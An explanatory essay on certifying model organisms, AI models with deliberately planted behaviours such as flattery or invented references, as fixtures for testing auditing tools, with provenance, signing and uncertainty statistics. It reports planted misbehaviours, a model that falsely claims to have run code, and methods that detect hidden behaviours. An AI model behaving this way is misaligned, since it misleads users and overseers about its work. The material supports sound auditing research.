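This record is good by current standards, but some entries need more detail, which the makers could easily add. The 3,000 scenarios for planting the behaviour include borderline cases in which it should not appear. These may help keep the off-trigger rate down, so the record should state how many there are. Outsiders can't ordinarily use the "helpful-only" Claude, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so they couldn't regenerate the conversations from the recipe. That is a good reason to store the data and list the hashes.

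Half of the AuditBench models first learned their behaviour from documents instead of conversations. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering it in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku turned this material into 40,000 documents. The models' later adversarial training also included 1,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. A reader whose record covered only the first stage might wrongly conclude that the models never saw the behaviour in a conversation.

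The merging step also needs a precise description. For each matrix *W* of the base model that it modifies, an adapter stores two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the software adds a multiple of their product to *W*. A rank of 64 means that *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain about one million. Leaving out the multiplying factors, the sum of two adapters would normally mean

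*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

But somebody who read that the researchers merged the adapters "by summing their weights" could instead add the stored matrices first, if both adapters had the same rank. That would give

*W* + (*B*₁ + *B*₂)(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁

The last two terms are untrained by-products. The first formula is almost certainly right because it reproduces the model as it was at the end of training, but the record should include the formula or the code.

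Even a complete record would rarely let anyone recreate exactly the same files. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the small rounding differences accumulate during training. A model retrained from the record is therefore a new fixture with new hashes, and somebody has to measure its behaviour again.

### NIST's draft standard for documentation

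NIST is preparing a proposal for a voluntary international standard on documenting AI models and datasets. Its *Extended Outline* (September 2025) has a place for nearly everything in the AuditBench record. The base model and the merging would go under "model lineage", and the hyperparameters and seed under "training protocols". The 6,000 conversations would have a separate document, with entries for the proportion of synthetic data, the chain of custody and a signed list of hashes.

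*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a full draft, followed in July 2026. It is less demanding than the outline, which had recommended filling in every field. The draft requires enough information "to determine whether a given model is the one described", which is the identity requirement in other words. But in its default template for models, the cryptographic signature, the lineage and the training protocol are optional, and a reference to the training data is only recommended. A developer could presumably claim to meet the identity requirement with a name and a version number, which would not be enough for a fixture.

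The draft also defines a model as its architecture and parameters alone, which leaves out the system prompt, the sampling settings and probably the chat template. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they found no principled way to include some surrounding components without documenting the entire system. An issuer of fixtures has an easier task, because any component that can change the certified rate belongs in the manifest.

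Issuers could still build on the draft. It lets anyone write a *profile*, a version of the templates for a particular use, which can make optional fields compulsory and add new ones. A profile for model organisms could require hashes, lineage and the training protocol, and add fields for the planted behaviour and the serving setup. Waiting for the final text would be sensible, because NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 for a "possibly final" revision, which will then go to a standards body that may change it further.

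NIST designed its templates for public documents, but an auditor who reads a fixture's provenance record before the test learns the answer. The issuer could publish only a hash of the record before the test and release the record afterwards. Anyone could then check that nobody had rewritten it to suit the results.

### What a digital signature proves

Anyone who can replace the files in a repository can usually replace the manifest beside them too. A *digital signature* protects against this. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this manifest.

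Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free program that signs a model with one command and verifies it with another. According to the documentation of a later version, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program first checks the signature on the list of file hashes, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the list.

The tester also needs to know whose signature it is. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes several options. A bare key has no name attached, so the tester must learn from another source who owns it. With a certificate from a recognised authority, the authority vouches for the owner. Sigstore's own method links the signature to an online account, and the tester enters the signer's expected identity. This step is essential because an impostor can also produce a valid signature under a different identity.

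One reason OpenSSF gives for signing models is that the team that trains a model is usually not the one that deploys it. Fixtures may pass through even more hands, from maker to issuer to tester. A sensible arrangement would be for the maker to sign the model files and the issuer to sign the certificate, including the manifest. The tester could then trace the files to the maker and the certified values to the issuer.

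A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular person or organisation signed them. It doesn't show that the tester's software has loaded them correctly or that they are the latest version, since an old, faulty release still has a valid signature. A quantized copy consists of different files, so the original signature doesn't cover it. Signing the model files also doesn't verify their history. The signing program's developers hope to include model-card information in the signed statement in future. Until then, an issuer can include the provenance record among the files it signs. The signature would prove who made the claims about the training but not whether they are true.

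Sharif proposes that developers also attest to the training data, sign quantized weights as well as full-precision ones, and tie signing keys to particular running models. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and has not been adopted as a standard. These measures would make it harder to pass off a false history, but they would not show that the training had worked.

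## Measuring the behaviour and putting an uncertainty on it

Once the behaviour is defined and the files are recorded, the issuer can run the model and count how often the behaviour appears. Suppose a judge flags 720 of 1,000 responses to trigger prompts. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives 1.4 percentage points, so an issuer might certify the trigger rate as 72% ± 3%. In the worked example below, a more careful issuer starts from the same count and arrives at 75% ± 8%.

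Metrologists generally follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes as the internationally accepted framework. They list everything that could have changed the result and express the effect of each item as a standard deviation, called its *standard uncertainty*. They then combine these figures into one and usually double it to get the *expanded uncertainty*, the number after the ±.

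AI researchers seldom get this far. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a first draft until the end of March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices are only now emerging. For a fixture, an issuer could proceed in this order:

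1. Fix the prompts, settings and scoring rule before seeing any results.
2. Sample several responses to every prompt.
3. Have people label some responses, and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs.
4. Run the base model on the same prompts.
5. Repeat the measurement on several serving setups.
6. Combine the uncertainties from steps 2, 3 and 5.

The model organism in this example and all the numbers are invented. The issuer sends the model 100 trigger prompts and collects ten responses to each.

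### Fixing the prompts and the scoring rule

An issuer who chooses prompts after seeing the responses can raise the measured trigger rate without changing the model, by dropping prompts that don't trigger the behaviour. The issuer may do this without meaning to mislead, because people tend to rewrite a prompt that doesn't seem to work. Before the first run, the issuer should therefore record the prompts, the number of samples, the judge's instructions and the treatment of unreadable replies in a dated document.

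The prompts should also be ones that the makers did not use to train or tune the model. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They held two sets of trigger prompts back from training. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the models did about equally well on one set, then reported the trigger rates on the other. Rates from the first set would probably have been slightly too high, since the researchers had tuned the models to it.

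### Why 1,000 responses are not 1,000 trials

For a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.014 when *p* = 0.72 and *n* = 1,000. The formula doesn't hold for repeated responses to the same prompt, because they aren't independent. A flattering model may praise one poem ten times out of ten and another only twice. After a few responses to the first poem, the tester can guess the rest, so they add little information.

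Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pooling all the answers gives the wrong standard error for this reason. The issuer should work out the rate for each prompt first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those rates:

*u*(prompts) = *s*/√*N*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the per-prompt rates and *N* is the number of prompts. In the example, *s* is 0.30, so the standard uncertainty is 0.30/√100 = 0.030, about twice the naive figure.

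Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the *design effect*, for which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

In this formula *n* is the number of responses per prompt, and *ρ* measures how alike the responses to one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than responses to different prompts) to 1 (identical). In the example *ρ* is about 0.385, so the design effect is about 4.5 and the 1,000 responses give about as much information as 224 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that the formula only approximates the variance, and recommends a fuller statistical model of the per-prompt rates for exact work.

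More sampling helps only up to a point. Miller divides the variance of the average into two parts:

variance = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*N*

*V* is the variance of the prompts' true rates, *W* is the average variance of single responses to the same prompt, and *K* is the number of responses per prompt. In the example, *V* is about 0.078 and *W* about 0.124. Increasing *K* from 10 to 100 would require 9,000 more responses and only reduce the uncertainty from 0.030 to 0.028. Sending 1,000 different prompts once each would reduce it to 0.014, and the naive formula would then be correct, provided the prompts are independent of one another. But good prompts take much more work than extra responses, so most issuers will probably choose something in between.

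Producing 1,000 prompts by filling in 20 templates brings the problem back, because prompts from the same template resemble each other. Miller's example is a mathematics test with 250 questions, each asked in several languages, for a total of 2,500. The naive standard error was 0.86 percentage points, and the one that allowed for the grouping was 1.62. For a test with several questions about each reading passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit, which in one experiment turns 670 judged responses into 52 units. That is close to the minimum, because according to *GYROval* the usual methods need about 50 groups, and with fewer they tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

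*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects more broadly to using the familiar ± interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. That interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. The example has only 100 prompts. The approximation is probably tolerable for a rate near 75%, but near 0% or 100% it can produce an interval that includes impossible values, such as 97% ± 8%. An issuer with few prompts or an extreme rate would do better to use a Bayesian model that includes the grouping, as that paper does.

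The certificate also has to state whether it counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. The evaluation used 328 prompts with five responses each. On four prompts (1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%), the model gave a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Readers can't calculate the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, because the report gave no count of them. It mentioned only that about half the responses to one of the four prompts were bad.

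Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make a model answer each prompt the same way every time, because this changes the quantity being measured. He imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. At the normal temperature, the model scores two thirds on average. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer, and its average score rises to three quarters. A trigger rate can shift in the same way, so the issuer should measure it at the temperature at which people will use the fixture.

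### The attached prompts or all prompts of the same kind

Whether the choice of prompts creates any uncertainty depends on what the issuer claims. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same average can estimate both, but the uncertainties differ. When NIST's researchers compared methods on three benchmarks with 22 language models, intervals based on the simple standard error were valid for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide for benchmark accuracy.

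A certificate can state a trigger rate for only the 100 attached prompts or for all requests of this kind. In the first case, every tester uses the same prompts, so the only sampling uncertainty comes from the randomness of the responses. In the example, that is √(0.124/1,000) = 0.011. In the second case, the issuer has to allow for having drawn these 100 prompts rather than another 100, and the uncertainty is 0.030.

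Auditing tools usually generate their own prompts, so the wider claim, which the example uses, is more useful for them. A tester who reruns the attached list to check a copy of the fixture needs the narrower uncertainty. The issuer can calculate both from the same 1,000 responses.

NIST's report also recommends a more elaborate method, the *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each tested model together. This method often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies, but their results on repeated attempts at the same question were more consistent for the penguin set. An issuer could use this breakdown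 to decide whether to add more prompts or collect more responses to each prompt.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* calls running statistical tests on a language-model judge's raw verdicts the most dangerous of the common choices. A judge can miss the behaviour or flag it where it is absent, and the issuer needs to know how often each mistake happens. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share it flags among responses that show the behaviour, and its *specificity* is the share it leaves unflagged among responses that don't.

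To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the issuer asks people to label some responses and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. In the example, the judge flags 190 of 200 responses that people say show the behaviour, so its sensitivity is 0.95. It leaves 194 of 200 clean responses unflagged, so its specificity is 0.97.

The responses it flags are the real cases it catches plus the clean responses it flags by mistake:

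observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

corrected rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.72 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.69/0.92 = 0.75. As a check, a judge of this quality would flag 95% of the 75% of responses that show the behaviour (71.25% of all responses) and 3% of the other 25% (0.75% of all responses), for a total of 72%.

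*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the example's judge, the measured rate is too low when the true rate is above 37.5% and too high when it is below. An off-trigger rate of 2% would be measured as 4.8%, because the judge wrongly flags 3% of clean responses and nearly all the responses are clean. An issuer who leaves out the correction will therefore report too low a trigger rate and too high an off-trigger rate, and both errors make the fixture look worse than it is.

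The correction has an uncertainty of its own, because the issuer estimated sensitivity and specificity from only 200 responses each. From the variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive, the judge's part is:

*u*(judge)² = [*θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀]/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *θ* is the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, *m*₁ is the number of labelled responses that show the behaviour, and *m*₀ is the number that don't. In the example, *u*(judge) is 0.013. The same denominator also increases the uncertainty from the prompts from 0.030 to 0.030/0.92 = 0.033.

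A poor judge makes the denominator small. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the denominator would be 0.20, and dividing by it would multiply every uncertainty in the numerator by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases. In metrology, Beauchamp and colleagues advise laboratories to find and remove the cause of a bias instead of correcting for it, because corrections add assumptions and uncertainty. An issuer should therefore improve the judge's instructions until the correction is small before measuring the remaining error.

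### Labels that the correction can rely on

The 400 responses that people label should include some that the judge did not flag. Otherwise none of the judge's misses will be in the sample, and the judge's sensitivity will appear to be perfect. The labellers should not know the judge's verdicts. The responses should also come from many prompts, for the same reason as in the main measurement. Ideally, these prompts should be outside the 100, because the variance formula assumes that the two sets of data are independent.

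If a model misbehaves on 75% of trigger prompts, people would have to read about 800 responses to those prompts to find 200 clean ones. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, with perhaps ten responses of each kind, and then labelling more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty. For the trigger rate in the example, sensitivity matters far more than specificity. Labelling about 320 responses that show the behaviour and 80 that don't would reduce *u*(judge) from 0.013 to 0.011 and require much less reading. For the off-trigger rate, most of the labels should go to clean responses.

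Taking the clean responses from the base model would be easier still, but it might give the wrong specificity. A fixture trained to flatter may produce many borderline replies that the base model never produces, and these are harder to judge correctly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that the judge performs equally well on both models.

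The same assumption, that the judge's error rates stay constant, matters within a single study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On 164 pairs of comments labelled by people, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these figures to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and they list the need for constant error rates as a limitation. An issuer can check this assumption by comparing the judge's error rates on long and short responses, or on blatant and subtle cases.

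Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction against newer methods because it stays unbiased when the labelled responses differ in distribution from the tested ones. This holds if only the proportion of real cases differs, but not if the judge's error rates differ too, because the formula uses the error rates measured on the labelled responses. A newer method adjusts the rate that people found in the labelled sample by the difference between the judge's rate on all responses and its rate on that sample. This can be more precise, and it is a reasonable choice if the issuer draws the labelled sample at random from the fixture's own responses.

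The correction also changes what the certificate means. If the certificate defines the behaviour as whatever a named judge flags, the rate is 72% by definition and there is no judge error to correct. Correcting the rate to 75% defines the behaviour by human reading under the written scoring rule and makes the judge a measuring instrument. Most users want to know how often a person would say that the model misbehaves, so the human definition is usually better. It also lets the issuer calibrate a new judge on the same labelled responses if the company behind the old one withdraws it.

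### Running the base model alongside

Suppose the judge flags 5% of the unmodified model's responses to the same 100 prompts. The correction reduces this to about 2%, so training accounts for about 73 of the fixture's 75 percentage points. The limited number of labelled clean responses alone gives the 2% a standard uncertainty of 1.3 points, so the unmodified model may never show the behaviour.

Running the judge on the base model can also reveal its false alarms. On prompts without the trigger, Szablewski and colleagues found that their judge flagged 0.02% of the base models' responses, which they attributed to imperfect prompts and mistakes by the judge. At most 0.02% of those responses were therefore wrongly flagged. The trained models' rate was 0.14% on average, with a maximum of 1.0%, so the researchers could reasonably conclude that training had caused a slight leak. The judge in the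 invented example, with a 3% false-alarm rate, could not have detected a difference that small. Certifying that a control model lacks a behaviour is harder, because the whole claim rests on such small rates.

### Differences between serving setups

The same files can give different rates on different serving setups, much as bottles in a batch of reference material can differ. ASTM International, a standards organisation that sells reference materials for the petroleum industry, tests a batch for homogeneity using *one-way analysis of variance* (Bond and Carson, 2026). This method separates differences between units from differences between repeat measurements of one unit.

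The issuer can treat setups like bottles. In the example, the certificate covers five setups, and the issuer runs the full measurement twice on each, with the same prompts and the same judge. Using the same prompts everywhere means that their difficulty can't cause the differences. The corrected trigger rates are:

| Setup | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Processor A, older software** | 71.5% | 72.5% | 72% |
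| **Processor A, newer software** | 74.5% | 73.5% | 74% |
| **Processor B, older software** | 73.5% | 76.5% | 75% |
| **Processor B, newer software** | 77.5% | 74.5% | 76% |
| **Processor C, newer software** | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78% |

The means would differ somewhat even if the setups were equivalent, because the model's responses are partly random. The analysis estimates this random part from the repeat runs and subtracts it:

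*s*(setups)² = (*MS*between − *MS*within)/*n*

*MS*within is the average variance of the runs on one setup, here 2 in squared percentage points. *MS*between is the variance of the five setup means, 5, multiplied by the number of runs per setup, *n* = 2, which gives 10. The variance between setups is therefore (10 − 2)/2 = 4, and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, or 0.02.

The issuer should not divide this figure by the square root of five, because that would give the uncertainty of an average. A tester has one setup, just as a laboratory has one bottle, and needs to know how far that setup's result may lie from the certified value.

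An estimate from five setups is rough, and the true figure could easily be twice as large. The formula can also give a negative number when the repeat runs differ more than the setups do. Issuers usually enter zero in that case, but the result may only mean that the runs were too noisy to reveal a difference between setups. More runs would show whether one exists.

The issuer must also choose which setups to include. A certificate restricted to one processor and one software version would need no uncertainty component for differences between setups, but few testers could use it. Including setups that quantize the model would let more testers use the certificate but would probably widen the interval. If one setup gives a very different rate from the rest, the issuer should exclude it by name or certify it separately, because a single wide interval would hide the problem from users of the other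 setups.

### Combining the uncertainties

Bond and Carson give the rule that producers of reference materials use. The combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is correct when the sources are independent. For the example:

*u* = √(0.033² + 0.013² + 0.020²) ≈ 0.04

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Share of the combined variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts and sampling, after the judge correction** | 0.033 | 65% |
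| **Judge's sensitivity and specificity** | 0.013 | 10% |
| **Serving setups** | 0.020 | 25% |
| **Combined** | **0.040** | **100%** |

Multiplying by 2 gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.08, so the certificate reads: "Trigger rate 75% ± 8% (multiplier 2, level of confidence about 95%)." The exact multiplier for a bell curve would be 1.96, but Beauchamp and colleagues say that rounding up to 2 does no harm and is easier to explain to customers. They also warn that the remaining 5% of values often lie much further out than they would on a bell curve.

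The naive standard error of 0.014 would have given an interval from about 69.2% to 74.8%. This interval is less than half as wide as it should be, and it is centred on the wrong value because the issuer had not corrected for the judge. It narrowly excludes 75%, the careful issuer's best estimate.

The issuer can also use the table to decide where to spend money. Doubling the number of human labels would leave the uncertainty at about ± 8%. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 400 would reduce it to about ± 6%, and the setups would then be the largest source of uncertainty. For the 100 attached prompts alone, the result is already 75% ± 5%.

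Issuers who distrust the formulas can combine the uncertainties by simulation. The researchers who used GPT-5.4 to compare reviewers' comments resampled their 82 papers 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result each time. In each round they also drew random values for sensitivity and specificity, with a spread that reflected how precisely they had measured each one. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An issuer would resample prompts instead of papers and could add a random shift for the setup in each round. This method works better than the formulas for lopsided distributions, which are common when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

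### Traceability without a physical unit

An ethanol value can be traced through a chain of comparisons to the International System of Units, but a flattery rate has no reference unit like the kilogram. It is a ratio of two counts, and the only difficulty is deciding which responses to count.

In the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, the entry *metrological traceability* allows a measurement procedure to be the reference at the end of a traceability chain. NIST's standard cigarette is one example. A value for the dietary fibre in a food can also be traceable to a published laboratory method, and the property values of ASTM's petroleum materials are traceable to ASTM's own test methods.

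In the example, the certified rate depends on the judge's verdicts, the judge's error rates are estimated from 400 human labels, and the labels depend on the written scoring rule. Each step needs a record and an uncertainty, and the step from the rule to the labels is the easiest to neglect. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. An issuer should have at least two people label each response independently, report how often they agreed, and describe how they resolved disagreements. JCGM's entry also requires the time when the reference was used, so the certificate should date the labels and name the version of the judge.

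This traceability is weaker than that of dietary fibre measurements. Beauchamp and colleagues reserve the approach for procedures that are well documented, typically by a standards organisation or a government agency, and known and accepted by the people who make such measurements. No procedure for measuring a planted behaviour appears to have that status yet. For now, a certificate can be traceable only to the issuer's own document, so two issuers' flattery rates won't be comparable. A shared procedure for a few common behaviours, with public prompts and public labelled responses, would improve comparability more than further precision from any one issuer.

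*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that measuring whether a model schemes or colludes may have more in common with psychological testing than with physical metrology. Very repeatable scores on an honesty questionnaire don't show that the questionnaire measures honesty. An issuer can avoid much of this problem by certifying only how often responses of a defined kind occur, and leaving claims about the model's goals or character off the certificate. Such a certificate won't satisfy users of constructed model organisms, who want a model that really schemes.

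According to JCGM's entry, traceability doesn't guarantee that a result is free of mistakes or that its uncertainty is adequate for the purpose. If the issuer loads the wrong chat template in all ten runs, the result will be wrong even though it is traceable and repeatable.

### What the interval leaves out

The ± 8% interval applies to other prompts only if they come from the same source as the original 100. If one language model wrote all the prompts, the interval applies only to further prompts from that model with the same instructions. An auditor who writes in a different style, asks about other subjects or takes ten turns to reach the point may find a rate well outside the interval. Testing more prompts from the original source would not reveal this difference.

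An issuer can test whether the measured rate depends on the set of prompts by asking other people, or another language model, to write a second set from the same description of the behaviour. If the second set gives a different rate, say 55%, the issuer should certify both rates and state which kind of prompt each applies to. It should not widen the interval to include both, because the two rates describe different quantities.

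The interval also doesn't cover differences between judges or between human labellers. A tester's judge may flag 60% or 85% of the same responses, depending on its errors, so the tester has to correct for those errors before comparing the result with the certificate. If two judges still disagree after correction, at least one set of error rates is wrong, or the labellers applied the scoring rule differently. A second group of labellers, working only from the written rule, would show whether the rule is clear enough. If their labels put the trigger rate at 65%, the issuer needs a better rule before issuing any certificate.

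## Certifying that a control model lacks the behaviour

Suppose a buyer will accept an auditing tool only if a tester shows, with 95% confidence, that it raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of clean models. A tool that raises no alarms on 60 control models just meets this requirement. But if one of the 60 is mislabelled and actually has the behaviour, the tester will count a correct flag on it as a false alarm. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate then rises to almost 8%, and the tool fails the requirement.

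The issuer of a control model has to vouch that the behaviour is absent, but no amount of testing can show that a model would never produce it, because there is always another prompt to try. The issuer can therefore certify only that the behaviour appears in less than a stated share of responses to prompts of a stated kind.

### An upper bound from zero hits

Suppose the issuer draws *n* prompts at random, collects one response to each, and finds the behaviour in none of them. If the true rate is *p*, each response has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, and all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

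(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 1,000 clean responses, the issuer can put the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean responses. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one response does show the behaviour, the 95% bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. One such response needn't prevent certification, but the issuer has to report it and can't drop the prompt without disclosing that.

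The usual standard error is useless here because it is zero whenever the count is zero. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, tested each model on 1,000 prompts without the trigger and reported many of the rates as 0.0 ± 0.0. By the rule of three, the true rate behind any of these zeros could be as high as 0.3%.

The rule also assumes independent trials, but repeated responses to one prompt are not independent. With ten responses to each of 100 prompts, the bound lies between 0.3% and 3%. The issuer can't tell where, because data without any hits contain no information about whether hits cluster by prompt. The cautious choice is to count prompts rather than responses, so the issuer of a control should send many prompts once each.

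### Cotton without a modified gene

Laboratories that test for genetically modified cotton need ordinary cotton to check for false alarms. AOCS, a scientific society for oils, fats and proteins, sells it as a powder. According to AOCS's *Certificate of Analysis for 1012-A2* (2025), the supplier, Syngenta, tested 3,000 seeds in six groups of 500 for a modification called COT102 and found it in none. The certified value is 0 g/kg, with an uncertainty of 1.0 g/kg.

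Three divided by 3,000 is 0.001, which is 1 g/kg if modified seeds weigh as much as ordinary ones. The certificate describes the uncertainty as the upper bound of impurity and names the program SeedCalc8 but gives no formula. AOCS's *1012 A2 Report* adds that the impurity is below 1 g/kg "with 95% confidence". For another batch of cotton, AOCS's *Certificate of Analysis for 0804-A2* (2025) reports 3,750 negative seeds and an uncertainty of 0.8 g/kg, which is 3/3,750. AOCS almost certainly used the rule of three or an exact calculation that rounds to the same figures.

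The uncertainty extends only upward from zero, because the cotton can't contain a negative amount. AOCS treats every value between 0 and 1.0 g/kg as equally likely, so users get a standard uncertainty of about 0.29 g/kg by dividing 1.0 g/kg by 2√3, instead of the 2 used for an ordinary ± uncertainty. The issuer of a control model with no hits in 3,000 independent trials could do the same and state a rate of 0%, an upper bound of 0.1% and a standard uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points.

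AOCS claims only that this one modification is absent, and the cotton could contain others. An issuer should be equally specific, because a control model certified to lack flattery may still produce made-up references.

A separate, accredited laboratory also checked ten vials of the powder. It measured COT102 relative to a gene that the cotton does contain, so a failed test would not be mistaken for a clean sample. An issuer can make a similar check by running the same prompts and judge on the matching model organism. If the model organism shows the behaviour on 75% of the prompts and the control on none, the prompts can clearly elicit it.

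### The floor set by the judge

A judge that wrongly flags 3% of clean responses, like the one in the earlier worked example, would flag about 90 of 3,000 responses from a perfect control. Correcting for the judge's errors isn't enough, because an estimate of the 3% from 200 labelled responses is too rough to reveal whether the control shows the behaviour in 1% or 2% of its responses. The rule of three also applies to the judge. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of clean responses, the issuer would need to test it on about 3,000 responses labelled clean, and it would have to flag none of them.

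It is much cheaper to have people read all 90 flagged responses. If none shows the behaviour, the count is zero. The judge's misses remain, so the issuer should divide the bound by the judge's sensitivity:

upper bound ≈ 3/(*n* × sensitivity)

With a sensitivity of 0.95, the bound for 3,000 responses rises from 0.100% to 0.105%. The issuer has to measure the sensitivity on responses from the model organism, because the control should not produce any that show the behaviour.

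The judge in Szablewski and colleagues' study had a much lower floor. They report a rate of 0.02% for ordinary models, which works out at one flagged response in 6,000 (1,000 prompts for each combination of two models and three behaviours). The judge flagged that response for an apparent preference for Italian food, the behaviour on which it was least reliable. On a labelled validation set, it was right 89% of the time about Italian food and 99% of the time about the other two behaviours. The floor was probably so low because the researchers had removed any prompts on the trigger's topic, which left few responses that could confuse the judge.

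One flagged response in 6,000 is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.08%, so a trained model with one flagged response in 1,000 cannot be distinguished from an ordinary model. The trained models' average of 0.14% is only slightly above that limit. But the highest count for any model in the main analysis was ten flagged responses, which is too many to attribute to errors by the judge. One variant that the researchers excluded from that analysis reached 2.0%.

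On trigger prompts, the ordinary models showed the three behaviours much more often, in between 3% and 21% of their responses. The highest rate, unsurprisingly, was for mentioning submarines in answers about military matters. An issuer can't honestly certify that such a model lacks the behaviour, but can certify the rate and explain that it is normal for a model without the planted fixation.

### When questioning can't tell the models apart

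A bound applies only to the kind of prompt the issuer tried. Kane and colleagues' ten attacks didn't distinguish their model organisms from the controls, so an issuer who had only those results could have certified the model organisms as controls.

The same can happen with a model that has no planted behaviour. The openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this on their test prompts, and another research team needed a large automated search to find prompts that cause it. Anyone who had used this model as a ready-made control for that behaviour could have recorded no false claims in testing and wrongly labelled the model as lacking the behaviour.

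Kane and colleagues separated the models with a method they call *limited-parameter finetuning*:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Pick a small fraction of the model's trainable parameters at random and fine-tune only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Every few steps, have a judge score how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts.
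4. Repeat with other fractions, and with a comparison model or a comparison behaviour.

A model that already misbehaves in some situations only has to learn to do so everywhere, which seems to take fewer parameters than learning the behaviour from scratch. The difference between such a model and one that lacks the behaviour appears only at intermediate parameter counts, because neither model learns anything with too few parameters and both learn the behaviour with too many. Some behaviours are also harder to learn than others, so the researchers divide the final score by the score the same model reaches when all its trainable parameters can change.

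With 5% of the parameters, each of the five model organisms showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. The researchers then compared the model organisms with one another, without controls. Four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour but not the others'. The exception was laziness, which none of the models learned well.

The method also separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed the researchers' re-test from unmodified Qwen3-14B. The examples don't have to match the planted behaviour exactly. For the model that invents references, they only credited a paper to the wrong author. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fine-tuning 5% of the parameters recovered 0.64 of the full score for pretending to have run code. It recovered nothing for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the automated search had looked for but not found.

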